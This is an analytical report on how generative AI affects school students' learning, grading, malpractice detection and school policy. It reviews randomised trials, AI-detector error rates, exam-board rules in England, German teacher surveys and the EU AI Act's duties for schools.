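Students also did worse on word problems under supervision. Their odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. If students used to get 70% right, a drop of that size would leave them with about 64%.

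The researchers could not see who used AI, so another change might explain the results. If students had become weaker readers, for example, they would have done worse on word problems than on graphs. But weaker readers would probably take more time over a word problem, not less, so AI is the better explanation. Rismanchian, one of the researchers, told FutureEd's *From the Field* that the same thing might be happening in "writing, science, everything", but the study covers only maths.

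University trials suggest why the effect varies so much. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. The AI group scored higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and still had a smaller advantage a week later. They spent less time writing and used the time saved to read and look things up.

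The gains lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. This seems to support the distinction between Tom and Max, though this comparison is weaker than the main result because only access to AI was randomly assigned. Students chose how to use it, and the more interested ones may have chosen to ask for explanations.

Walker and colleagues include a Brazilian trial in which 85 business students prepared a presentation. Students who used ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, while the others spent 5.8, but the ChatGPT group did not use the saved time to study. In a surprise test 45 days later, they understood the topic less well than the others. This is one of the few trials that tested students more than a few days afterwards.

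Showing students the answer sometimes works better than withholding it. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation scored higher afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints. The explanation may be why this result seems to contradict the Turkish one, since the Turkish students could copy a bare answer. In another trial, with 122 high-school students in Belgium and Spain, students performed better with a chatbot that explained its reasoning step by step than with one that gave only the solution. A beginner may learn more from a clear worked example than from guessing after a vague hint.

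### How firmly the reviews conclude

The most useful summary for schools is Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), the November review by Walker and colleagues. K-12 is the American term for all the school years. Of the 1,686 papers in Stanford's collection, only 52 met its standard for showing cause and effect, and 42 of those were about tools for students. Many of the papers that didn't meet it describe how people use AI or what they think of it, which can be useful but doesn't show whether AI works.

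Walker and colleagues conclude that AI "appears more likely" to support learning when students use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, but that neither use improves learning consistently. They say that differences in tools, tasks and students make it hard to know whether the type of use explains the results, and that nobody has yet shown whether any gains last. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, likewise reports that some uses are more promising than others, but that almost all come with caveats.

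That caution is justified, especially for European schools. According to the review's tables, only 17 of the 42 studies of student tools included school students. The tables list no trials in France, Italy or Poland, three of the six countries in Epson's survey.

*Digital Education Outlook 2026* (OECD, 2026) is more confident. Its online summary says that students who use general-purpose chatbots produce better work, but this advantage disappears or reverses in exams without AI. It also says that tools with a clear teaching purpose "tend to show sustained improvements in learning".

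The first conclusion has good support, but the second is too strong. GPT Tutor had a clear teaching purpose but did not improve exam scores. A trial with 241 German students in grades 7 to 9 found no significant difference in knowledge between standard ChatGPT and versions with added prompts about motivation or study strategies. The OECD's report was out by February 2026, before several of the trials in the Stanford review, so it could not consider them.

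The OECD's editorial also summarises the Turkish trial misleadingly. It gives the practice gains for both chatbots, then says students performed 17% worse once they lost access. Readers could easily think the 17% figure applied to both groups, when only the students with the ordinary chatbot did clearly worse.

Some meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one figure, report averages much more favourable to AI. Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, reports that a new review judged recent meta-analyses to be fatally flawed. Combining studies can't correct flaws in the studies themselves. If half of them tested students who still had the chatbot, for example, the average would mix assisted performance with learning.

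Microsoft (2025), which sells AI to schools, acknowledged that there were no long-term data on learning and few studies in schools. More recent work has added school trials but no long-term data. *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026) describes a new Harvard resource based on those studies, which also shows that the effects can depend on a child's age and the skill in question. A school should therefore be wary of applying a result from university programming to a class of eleven-year-olds.

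### Spelling and basic maths

In Epson's survey, 81% of teachers had noticed students who think they don't need to learn spelling or basic maths because of AI, but that attitude doesn't show that students spell or calculate worse. The trials can't settle this either, because none of the student studies in the Stanford tables reports a result for spelling or mental arithmetic.

The closest evidence comes from maths practice, and it differs by age. The high-school students in ALEKS cut their time on word problems by almost a third, while the youngest students, in grade 5, showed no detectable change. Most children learn to spell and do simple sums before that age, and few children that young seem to use AI much. In a representative 2024 Swiss survey cited by the OECD, about 8% of primary students used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 30% in lower secondary school and about half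 in general upper secondary. The primary figure is probably higher now, but in 2024 most primary students used AI too rarely to have lost much practice because of it.

There is little evidence of benefits at that age either. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a paper on primary maths, cites one study in which a ChatGPT-based system improved children's work on word problems, but warns against generalising from it. The paper also suggests that young children may be less likely to question a chatbot's answers, because they are still learning to monitor their own thinking.

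Calculators and spell-checkers gave students a similar excuse for not learning basic skills long before ChatGPT. The excuse is weak, because people need those skills to notice mistakes. A student who types 19 + 21 instead of 19 × 21 will get 40, and she will see that it's wrong only if she knows the answer should be close to 400. To find out whether AI is eroding such skills, researchers could let some classes use it for homework for a year, then compare their scores with the other classes' scores on handwritten dictation and arithmetic tests.

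### Critical thinking

The 88% of teachers who say that students see AI as an easy way to avoid critical thinking are also describing an attitude, but here evidence about behaviour supports them, though it doesn't show that nearly all students think this way. "What is the answer?" was the most common message to the ordinary chatbot in Turkey. In Estonia, students in grades 6 to 12 most often said they used AI to get better scores, make tasks easier and save time, according to the OECD.

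Whether the habit of using AI makes students worse at thinking is a separate question, and the trials that test it are small and short. In one trial that Walker and colleagues include, 91 German university students had 20 minutes to research a scientific topic with either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT group found the task less demanding but gave weaker reasoning for their recommendations. This shows that they thought less carefully about that task, but it doesn't show that they had lost the ability to think carefully.

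In another trial, 55 students and university staff wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without any tools. Of those who used ChatGPT, 83% couldn't quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 11% of the others. This suggests that the ChatGPT users had paid little attention to the text, but someone can forget an essay's wording and still judge an argument well.

The trial with 90 Taiwanese tenth-graders measured critical thinking more directly and found an improvement. ChatGPT asked the students questions about their reasoning and commented on their answers, so they had to do the thinking. The OECD reports that some studies of AI in group work found large improvements in critical thinking, although it calls the evidence limited. A chatbot that only answers questions is unlikely to have the same effect.

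Other studies only compare people who use AI a lot with people who use it less. Gerlich (2025), for example, is a survey that compared people's reported use of AI with their critical thinking. It can show that the two are correlated, but not that AI use weakens critical thinking. Seminar slides from Victoria University of Wellington nevertheless list it next to the essay experiment as evidence that AI reduces critical thinking and memory.

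An invented school of 200 students shows the problem. Half of them enjoy hard problems and score 70 on a reasoning test, and the other half don't and score 50. AI has no effect on anyone's score. But only 20 of the keen students use AI heavily, compared with 80 of the others. The heavy users then average

(20 × 70 + 80 × 50) ÷ 100 = 54,

and the light users average 66. A survey would find a gap of 12 points, although banning AI would not raise a single score. Researchers can adjust for enjoyment of hard problems if they have measured it, but they can't measure every such difference. A trial avoids this difficulty because chance decides who uses the AI.

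None of these trials followed school students through a year of ordinary AI use and then tested their reasoning without it. Until one does, there isn't enough evidence to claim either that AI is destroying young people's ability to think or that it is harmless.

### What the evidence supports

The teachers in Epson's survey agreed that AI has a negative effect when students use it "to complete their schoolwork". The evidence mostly supports them if they understood this as letting AI do the work, but the statement is too broad if they meant any use of AI for school.

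It would be more accurate to say that secondary and university students tend to learn less from an exercise when AI does the part the exercise was meant to teach. The harm is most likely when they can get the answer without an explanation and don't spend the saved time studying. It is less likely when the AI explains or comments and the students still have to solve the problems or write the text themselves, although even then they often learn no more than they would from a textbook or a teacher. There is too little evidence to say whether the teachers are right about primary schools or about effects that last longer than a few months.

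## Judging whether a grade was earned when students can use AI

A student who lets AI do an exercise may learn less from it and still get a better mark. In Epson's survey, 72% of teachers believed students may be getting grades they are not entitled to because of AI. In the company's earlier survey, as TechRound reports, 54% said AI use was leading to poorer exam results because students struggled to perform without it. Both could be right if AI raises homework marks and lowers exam marks. A teacher needs a rule for deciding whether a grade was earned.

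### What makes a grade undeserved

A grade is undeserved if it credits a student for work that the rules required her to do herself but that she didn't do. Two schools with different rules can therefore reach different verdicts on the same essay. If a teacher allows AI, a top mark may be deserved and still be a poor guide to what the student can do alone.

The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main UK exam boards, sets rules for students' use of AI in *AI Use in Assessments* (2025). Students can use AI as a source in much of their coursework if they name the tool and the date, hand in a copy of their questions and its answers, and explain how they used the answers. Acknowledging the AI keeps a student within the rules but earns no marks, because the marker can't reward anything the student did not achieve independently.

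Suppose three students have a history essay to write at home. The first has AI write it. If he hands it in as his own, he has committed malpractice, and the only difficulty is proving it. If he admits that AI wrote it, the essay contains almost none of his own work to mark.

The second student takes an outline from a chatbot and writes the essay herself. Her grade depends on what the mark scheme rewards. In one of JCQ's worked examples, a piece of A-level history coursework would otherwise deserve 22 to 24 marks, but the marker gives it 20 because the student relied on AI, with acknowledgement, for the part comparing three historical works. By the same logic, she would keep her marks for evidence and argument and might lose a few for organisation. If she hid her use of the chatbot, she broke the rules whether or not the outline improved her mark.

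The third asks AI to correct his grammar. JCQ requires students to use their own words, so a tool that adds missing commas is less of a problem than one that rewrites whole sentences. In a language exam, even adding commas may be a problem, because the exam partly tests correct writing.

Students can easily misjudge these limits. One art student researched in their own language and translated the material into English with DeepL, without realising that DeepL uses AI. The student had not acknowledged the tool and got zero for that component. In another case, a school had warned its business students about plagiarism but had never mentioned AI. Two of them still got zero for the affected parts, although one had thought asking ChatGPT was no different from asking a teacher. A school can prevent some of these mistakes by stating on each assignment whether students may use AI for ideas, outlines,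 corrections or translation.

### The teacher's judgement

The teacher's impression of the text is the weakest check, though it takes no extra work and is often what first raises suspicion. JCQ advises teachers to compare the work with what the student writes in class. It also lists warning signs, such as American spelling, references that do not exist, and typed work from someone who normally writes by hand.

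Many of these signs are easy to remove. A student can ask for British spelling and a 15-year-old's vocabulary, and current chatbots can look up real sources. Teachers may also suspect the wrong people, because they notice when a weak student suddenly writes well but not when a strong student uses AI every week.

In 2023, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted GPT-4's answers to unsupervised psychology exams under the names of invented students. The markers, who did not know about the test, failed to flag 94% of the answers. A school teacher who has read a student's work all year should do better, but the result shows the risk of relying on style alone.

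### Detection software

AI detectors estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. As JCQ explains, language models tend to produce common combinations of words, while people vary their wording more, so predictable text gets a higher score. A student can lower the score by editing what the chatbot wrote.

Detectors can also flag honest students whose writing is predictable. People writing in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, and JCQ lists competency in English among the factors that affect a detector's accuracy. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of them to AI, but they were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. Newer detectors may be much better. Still, a school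 with many second-language writers should ask the seller for error rates for that group, because an overall average can hide a high rate among them.

Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations if few students cheat. The next table assumes 200 essays and a tool that catches 80% of those written by AI and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These rates are illustrative.

| | 60 essays written by AI | 10 essays written by AI |
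|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 48 | 8 |
| Honest essays flagged | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | About 1 in 18 | About 1 in 3 |
| AI essays missed | 12 | 2 |

The tool is equally accurate in both columns. But when only ten essays come from AI, it can flag at most ten correctly, and there are 190 honest essays it could flag by mistake. A teacher who assumes a flagged student is almost certainly guilty because the tool is 98% accurate would be wrong about a third of the time.

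Published error rates vary widely. Turnitin, which sells a detector, has advertised a false-flag rate below 1% for documents in which it finds at least 20% AI text. At exactly 1%, about one flag in five would be wrong in the second column. Prolific's detector made no errors on 249 test surveys, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.2%, and the detector may perform differently on school essays. If all the honest writers were working in a second language and the tool wrongly flagged 61% of them, 116 of its 124 flags would be false.

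JCQ suggests that using more than one detector may help. If two detectors each wrongly flagged 2% of honest essays, and their mistakes were independent, both would flag only one honest essay in 2,500 (0.02 × 0.02). But detectors that both look for predictable wording will tend to make the same mistakes, so a second flag adds much less evidence than it would if the mistakes were independent. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), an advice note from England's exams regulator, tells exam boards to treat such tools as sources of evidence and not to let them decide a case alone, which is sound advice for schools too.

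### Drafts and conversations

Drafts are better evidence because they show how the work developed. The version history in a word processor can show whether a student added to an essay over several evenings or pasted it in all at once. JCQ recommends looking at intermediate stages and having students do enough of the work in class for the teacher to recognise it as theirs.

This check is better at clearing honest students than at catching determined cheats. A student can retype a chatbot's essay slowly or ask it for three rough drafts. A sudden paste may also be innocent, for example if the student wrote the text in another program. In TechRound's article, Gailene Nelson of Turnitin warns that AI agents can now complete and submit assignments with little trace. Turnitin sells products for this problem, but the warning is plausible.

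A short conversation with the student is harder to fake. Ofqual's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) recommends that teachers who suspect AI use should ask the student to explain their thinking and describe how they worked, and start the school's malpractice procedure only if concerns remain. Good questions are about the student's choices, such as why they used one source rather than another or what they cut from the first draft.

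Talking to each student in a class of 30 for five minutes takes two and a half hours. Talking only to the students flagged in the second column of the table takes about an hour. But shy students and those speaking a second language may explain good work badly. A student can also study an AI-written essay until he can defend it, in which case he has learned something but still didn't write it. If doubt remains, the teacher can ask the student to write a paragraph on the same topic in class.

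### Supervised assessment

Supervised work is the strongest check because the teacher doesn't have to work out afterwards where the text came from, but it isn't perfect. In one of JCQ's cases, a school had left internet access on for a GCSE student who was typing a religious studies exam. An examiner noticed American spellings and unusually sophisticated language, and detection software gave a high score. The student denied using AI. The board removed all the marks for that component, and later for other components.

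Small devices are a growing problem. Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (November 2026) asks exam boards to have invigilators trained by summer 2027 to spot misuse of wearable technology.

A poor supervised result doesn't prove that a student cheated on earlier homework either. She may have been ill or nervous, or may write better with a week to revise. The result is strong evidence of what she could do that day, but much weaker evidence of whether she did the earlier work herself.

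### How many students boards have penalised

Official figures show very few proven cases of plagiarism involving AI. Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports 100 in England in summer 2025, up from 85 a year earlier. They made up 2% of the 5,025 proven cases of student malpractice. By comparison, 2,225 cases involved phones or other communication devices.

About 1.38 million students took these qualifications. If 1% of them had misused AI in coursework, there would have been nearly 14,000 offenders, and 100 cases would represent fewer than one in a hundred of them. The 1% is only an assumption, but it shows why we can't tell from the official count how common undeserved grades are. The figures include only cases that ended in a penalty, and JCQ doesn't require schools to report a problem they find before the student signs a declaration that the work is their own. Ofqual's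 *Letter to awarding organisation chief executives about malpractice* (2026) notes that detected cases are relatively few but that teachers and school leaders are worried about the real extent of the problem.

Vocational courses in England had more AI cases than GCSEs and A levels, which get more attention. According to FE Week (2026), AI was involved in 320 of 420 plagiarism cases in one group of vocational qualifications in 2024-25. Vocational courses tend to use more coursework, which gives students more chances to misuse AI and assessors more chances to notice.

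### What has happened to marks since ChatGPT

Another approach is to look for marks that rose only where students could use AI. The largest studies come from universities, and their findings differ on how much it matters.

Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analysed more than 500,000 grades at a Texas university from 2018 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose 13 percentage points more in courses with a lot of writing and coding than in courses less exposed to AI. The rise was larger where homework counted for more of the grade. This suggests that AI did some of the work, because if it had only helped students learn, grades should have risen just as much in courses that relied on in-class exams.

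*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much less at another American university. The researchers compared courses by how much of the grade came from unsupervised work. Any effect of ChatGPT on average grades was small, and whether it existed at all depended on how they accounted for the pandemic. They could rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on a four-point scale, less than half the step from B- to B. Students with better test scores before university also still got better grades, to about the same degree as before ChatGPT.

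The two results are closer than they look. Chirikov estimates a rise of 0.12 points in average grades, but Zumel Dumlao and colleagues point out that this is the difference between a course with no writing or coding tasks and one with only those tasks. If their share rises from 20% to 70%, the same estimate implies a rise of about 0.06 points. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also discuss a study at an Israeli university that found rises of 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses graded mainly on work done at home, although these were not statistically significant in the study's strictest comparisons. The average change therefore appears modest, but a few students' grades could still be badly wrong, and lecturers may have limited the rise by returning to supervised work, as many at the second American university did after the pandemic.

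Some single courses have reported larger differences. *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (2025) describes a programming course of 41 students who could use AI at home but not in the exam. Their homework averaged 89 out of 100, about 26 points higher than their exam average. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a university course that replaced a take-home exam, in which students could use AI, with a supervised one. The failure rate rose to 18.4%, after four years between 2% and 6%. The researchers treat this as an association because other things changed at the same time.

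Gaps like these are not all due to AI. At home, students have more time, less stress and access to their notes, and homework is often easier than the exam. If the gap in the programming course had already been 18 points before ChatGPT, AI could explain only the other eight. Some students also had help long before chatbots. A report covered in FE News' *ChatGPT has undermined calls to replace written exams with coursework* describes widespread plagiarism over 20 years and coursework that parents or teachers had partly or wholly written. *The impact of coursework on attainment dependent on student characteristics*, a British analysis, found that results in courses with and without coursework differed between ethnic groups and subjects.

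A school can run a better test on its own records by comparing the gap between homework and supervised marks in each subject before and after 2022. If the gap has widened by ten points in essay subjects but not at all in mostly practical subjects, AI is a likely cause. Even then, the result would apply to the group and wouldn't prove that any one student had used AI.

### Changing coursework, and what it costs

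England's regulator, Ofqual, has moved from asking for better checks to planning changes to the assessments themselves. In March 2026, it asked exam boards for a more rigorous way for students and teachers to confirm that work is authentic. In an April advice note, it added that boards may need to remove or replace an assessment if no safeguard is good enough. *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reported in July that written coursework would face "far more scrutiny" in reformed qualifications. From September, the forms listed in Pearson's *Updated non examination assessment authentication sheets for all English qualifications* include a declaration on AI.

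In its November letter, Ofqual announced that it would soon propose changes to coursework in A-level history and the three A-level English subjects. It has not yet published the proposals, so schools cannot yet assume that coursework in these subjects will disappear.

Ofqual's decisions apply only to England. The other five countries that Epson surveyed have their own exam authorities. School-leaving exams in Italy, France, Germany and Poland already include oral parts, so those countries have experience with a format that many British schools use mainly for languages.

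More supervision has drawbacks. Ofqual warns that students without internet access may be unable to show the research skills that the coursework was meant to assess. It also warns that moderators who spend their time looking for AI use may do the rest of their job less well. A writer in Tes, a magazine for teachers, considers having students do English coursework under a teacher's supervision, but recalls that earlier versions were a "grim experience" for those who ran them.

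Oral exams take even more staff time. A teacher who gives 120 students ten minutes each needs 20 hours, not counting marking or a second examiner. Several of the specialists TechRound consulted also worry that students with anxiety, autism or language difficulties may know the material but struggle to explain it on the spot. Written exams have a similar problem. In a survey by The Invigilator that TechRound cites, more than a third of learners said they do worse in traditional exams because of stress.

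A school can supervise only part of a graded assignment. It can let students research and draft at home, have them write one section in class, and hold short conversations with those whose writing in class differs sharply from their writing at home. For practice work that doesn't count towards a grade, it can skip these checks and leave teachers more time for feedback.

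## Judging whether schools are keeping up: rules, training and the law

Teachers can apply checks like these only if their school has decided what students may do with AI. In Epson's survey, 80% worried that schools cannot make such decisions fast enough.

"Faster than schools can manage" compares two speeds. Testing it requires counting how many students use AI for school, how many schools have clear rules and how many teachers have had training, then counting again later, because a single count shows only how far behind schools are. Suppose students' use rises from 40% to 70% in a year, while the share of schools with clear rules rises from 10% to 50%. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 20, even though AI is still spreading quickly and most teachers may still be worried.

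### Germany as a worked case

Bitkom's *7 Prozent der Lehrkräfte haben schon ungeprüft Noten durch KI vergeben* (2026), published in October, reports that 57% of German teachers have clear rules on AI at their school. Half feel overwhelmed by AI, and 70% think students' use of it can hardly be controlled. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, wants the German states to give schools an AI budget of €15 per student a year, so evidence that schools are struggling helps its case.

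Bitkom's method is stronger than Epson's. For *Schule und KI* (2026), published in August, interviewers telephoned 501 secondary teachers in late May and June. *Wie stehen Lehrkräfte zur Digitalisierung der Schulen?* (Wintergerst, 2026), the slides presented by Bitkom's president, adds that Bitkom weighted the results using official school statistics and put the margin of error at four points. The figures published in October probably come from the same interviews. In both the August and October results, one in five teachers had used AI to check students' work. The October figure appears in the news agency pressetext's report *Lehrer vergeben ungeprüft Noten durch KI*.

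The October percentages also show that rules don't solve everything. At least 27% of teachers (57 + 70 − 100) have clear rules but think students' use can hardly be controlled. They make up at least 47% of the teachers with clear rules. That is understandable, because teachers can't see whether students follow a homework rule at home.

Students described the rules less favourably a year earlier. In a 2025 survey of 502 secondary students aged 14 to 19, Bitkom found that 65% used AI for school. Only 23% reported rules for the whole school, another 35% said individual teachers set their own, and 27% said there were none. Many schools may have written rules in the following year, which would explain the teachers' 57%. But 23% and 35% add up to 58%, so the two surveys would also be consistent if teachers counted their own classroom rules as clear rules "at their school". In that case, the same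 student could face different rules from each teacher.

Teachers may also not know the rules that exist. When Forsa surveyed 1,054 German teachers in December 2025 and January 2026, 29% had looked at their own school's AI rules, 14% knew of them but hadn't looked, and 49% didn't know of any. The survey included primary and special schools, where fewer teachers had looked at any rules. At academic secondary schools, 41% had.

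| What was counted in Germany | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Students who use AI for school | 65% | Bitkom, students, 2025 |
| Students who report rules for the whole school | 23% | Bitkom, students, 2025 |
| Teachers who have clear rules at their school | 57% | Bitkom, teachers, 2026 |
| Teachers who get an AI licence or account from their school | 46% | Bitkom, teachers, 2026 |
| Teachers who had training on digital technology in 2025/26 | 51% | Bitkom, teachers, 2026 |
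| Teachers who feel confident about the rules for students' use | 24% | Forsa, teachers, winter 2025/26 |
| Teachers who feel confident about the rules on AI and exams | 16% | Forsa, teachers, winter 2025/26 |

The training figure overstates preparation for AI because it includes courses on any digital topic. Even so, every measure of schools' preparation is lower than the measure of students' use. German schools are therefore behind, as the teachers in Epson's survey feared. We don't know whether they are falling further behind, because these surveys don't repeat the same question about rules with the same kind of respondents. The only available trend is in teachers' own use of AI, which rose modestly from 51% in 2024 to 58% in 2026.

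German teachers are behind on AI but not hostile to it. In Bitkom's August results, 89% said every student should learn to use it, 42% said it makes students stupid, and 36% said both. Two thirds called AI an opportunity for education, but that figure depends heavily on the wording. When Forsa let teachers answer that opportunities and risks balance out, 47% did, and only 26% saw mainly opportunities.

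### The other five countries

The closest UK counterpart to Bitkom's figure comes from the Education Policy Institute's *How can we empower teachers to use AI* (2026). In the National Education Union's February 2026 survey, only half of the teachers said their school had a policy on AI for staff and students. Since 76% of respondents used AI for work, at least 26% used it without knowing of any such policy.

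The institute, a research organisation in London, writes that teachers have adopted AI faster than many schools could develop suitable policies. This is the closest thing to independent support for Epson's headline, but it concerns teachers' use, and the 50% figure is a single count. The paper summarises a discussion among school leaders, academics and other experts that the institute and the union held in July. It is useful as informed opinion, but it is not a separate study confirming the union's data.

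France, Italy, Spain and Poland are harder to judge. The best common source is the OECD's 2024 teacher survey, which covers AI use and training but not whether schools have AI rules. It shows that few French teachers had covered AI in recent training, so French schools were probably further behind than most.

### What the EU AI Act requires of schools

Epson also claimed in its September release that the law requires schools to ensure their staff are AI-literate. AI literacy is the knowledge needed to use AI with an understanding of its abilities, limits and risks. The claim refers to Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, but it was already out of date when Epson published it.

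Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers "providers", which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and "deployers", which use them in their work. A school that gives its teachers a chatbot is a deployer. The original text required both to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The duty concerns people who use AI on the school's behalf, so it doesn't oblige a school to teach AI to its students. It is less clear what a school must do for teachers who use private accounts without asking, and a quarter of German teachers use private AI for school purposes.

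In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with measures that only encourage AI literacy, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. Parliament and the member states didn't go that far. Under the compromise, according to KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), providers and deployers must still take measures to help their staff develop AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. KI-Campus, a German AI learning platform, welcomed the result, and it has an obvious interest in a duty to train people.

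The change is part of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published it on 24 July 2026. It took effect three days later, six weeks before Epson's release came out. Epson's claim would be correct if it said that schools in the EU that use AI must take steps to help their staff understand it. The difference matters when a head teacher is offered "compulsory" certificates, because the Act doesn't require certificates or a fixed number of hours. A school that trains its staff sensibly and keeps a record of it should be in a good position.

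National market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, have enforced Article 4 since August 2026. The Act sets no specific fine for breaching the article, and each country decides whether and how far public bodies such as state schools can be fined. In Forsa's survey, only 4% of teachers had looked at the AI Act, and another 25% had heard of it.

Other parts of the Act could affect schools more, because they restrict particular uses.

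| Use of AI in a school | Legal status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Reading students' emotions from their faces or voices | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Deciding who gets a place at a school | High-risk | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Evaluating learning, including to decide what a student does next | High-risk | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing which level of education a student should have | High-risk | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
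| Watching for cheating during tests | High-risk | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Drafting lesson plans or practice questions | Normally neither | Article 4 applies |

A "high-risk" use is legal under strict conditions. The school must follow the supplier's instructions, have a competent person oversee the system, keep its records and tell the people affected. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. The European Outdoor Group's *Council final green light on AI Omnibus*, a trade body's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Omnibus also added new prohibitions. The ban on reading emotions, which specifically mentions education, predates the Omnibus.

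Ordinary teachers are most likely to encounter these rules when marking. Bitkom found that 7% of German teachers had given grades with AI without checking the result. From December 2027, a system meant for marking will normally count as high-risk. A school that marks with a general chatbot may take on some of the supplier's duties, because it has given the software a high-risk use that the supplier didn't intend. The Act makes exceptions for minor preparatory tasks, so a tool that only sorts essays by topic would probably not count as high-risk. Software that estimates whether homework came from a chatbot is a borderline case, since the Act refers to cheating "during tests".

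None of this binds UK schools, although Epson surveyed British teachers. Those schools must still follow data protection law and the exam boards' rules. Schools in the EU shouldn't treat the postponement as permission to let software grade students' work unchecked until 2027, because a wrong grade harms the student even before the rules apply.

### What governments have done

In October 2026, German education ministers updated the ten-year-old framework of digital skills that the states use as a common basis for teaching. According to the ministers' announcement, bildungsklick's *Was Schüler:innen im Umgang mit KI können sollen*, the framework keeps its six areas and adds AI skills to each. Students should learn to question AI-generated content and spot possible bias, be open about what AI wrote or edited, protect personal data, and deal with deepfakes and disinformation. The ministers also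 promised schools practical help.

Pölert (2026), in *KI-Update der KMK*, a German education blog, dates the decision to 16 October. Within a week, schools preparing staff training days on AI were asking him whether they should rewrite their media plans, though hardly anyone had read the decision. Their question shows the limits of a national framework, which sets out what students should be able to do by the time they leave school but leaves teachers to decide whether students may use a chatbot for a particular homework assignment.

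Other German guidance comes closer to that decision. In March 2026, Bavaria's education ministry sent all its schools a letter on fair assessment, *Sicherheit und Fairness bei der Durchführung von Leistungsnachweisen* (2026). It says that teaching students what AI can and cannot do is a central task, but that they must also be able to work without aids, in lessons as well as exams. Recommendations for vocational schools, which senior education officials approved on 12 November, have a different emphasis. Deutscher Bildungsserver's *Berufliche Schulen sollen zu Innovationstreibern für digitales und KI-gestütztes Lernen werden* reports that they call for exams that expressly allow students to work with AI, and for free access to systems that comply with privacy law.

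The two documents are compatible, because an apprentice who will use AI at work should practise with it, while a 12-year-old learning fractions should practise fractions. But a teacher who works in both kinds of school needs to know which principle applies to which task.

France has been more specific about age. In June 2025 its education ministry published a framework that allows students to use generative AI in class from about age 13, under a teacher's guidance. The framework counts it as cheating to hand in AI-generated work without permission and without any personal effort. French teachers therefore have a default rule for judging students' use of AI, which a general appeal to "responsible use" does not provide.

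Italy's education ministry issued guidelines for introducing AI in schools in 2025. A law from the same year requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI, so a lower secondary school can't tell a whole class to open a chatbot without first checking that it has consent for the younger pupils. In England, the Department for Education published safety expectations for AI products in January 2025 and free training materials for staff that June. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own school systems.

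Spain's regions run most of its schools, and the national ministry's guide to AI in education dates from 2024. Poland's government has used EU recovery money to equip schools with AI and science laboratories. Most of the Polish teachers Epson surveyed said teaching methods were lagging behind purchases, so equipment alone may not reassure them.

Approved tools matter as well as guidance, because a teacher can't check the privacy terms of every chatbot. German states have been introducing telli, a chatbot made for schools, but 19% of the country's secondary teachers have no school licence and use a private account for work. Bitkom wants a common list of vetted tools. Its members would like to be on the list, but the idea is still sensible because it would save thousands of schools from repeating the same legal check.

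Education ministers approved the Council of the EU's *Conclusions du Conseil sur les enseignants à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2026) on 11 May. The conclusions invite governments to include AI literacy in teachers' initial training and professional development, and ask the Commission to help explain schools' duties under the AI Act. They also distinguish general chatbots from software built for teaching, and warn that dependence on AI may gradually weaken critical thinking.

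The ministers' view that the whole school and the wider system should handle the change, without placing excessive burdens on individual teachers, is the most useful point for a head teacher. But in Germany, half of the teachers in Bitkom's August results said that progress with digital technology at their school often depends on the commitment of particular colleagues. The ministers' conclusions set no deadlines and provide no money, and as political statements they don't oblige any government to act.

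### The bans in New York and Los Angeles

Two large American school systems restricted AI instead. In September 2026, New York City stopped students from preschool to grade 8, about age 14, from using generative AI at school. Los Angeles did the same for all grades. Rubin reports in *Survey*, an article for the education news site EdSurge, that the restrictions will last at least a year. Meanwhile, a committee in Los Angeles is discussing recommendations, and older students in New York will have lessons on AI twice a year.

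New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, argued that children should get off screens, build relationships with their teachers and "wrestle with tough problems on their own". The trials give this some support, since students who can ask AI for the answer tend to practise less. There is little evidence that AI has benefits for the youngest children that would offset that risk. A pause also gives a school system time to write rules before habits form.

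But a school ban doesn't stop students from using AI at home, where they do much of the copying that teachers complain about. It also removes supervised uses, such as a chatbot that gives hints. Students whose parents can explain AI to them will learn about it anyway, but others may not. Keri Rodrigues of the National Parents Union, an American advocacy group, told Rubin that regulation should be targeted rather than sweeping.

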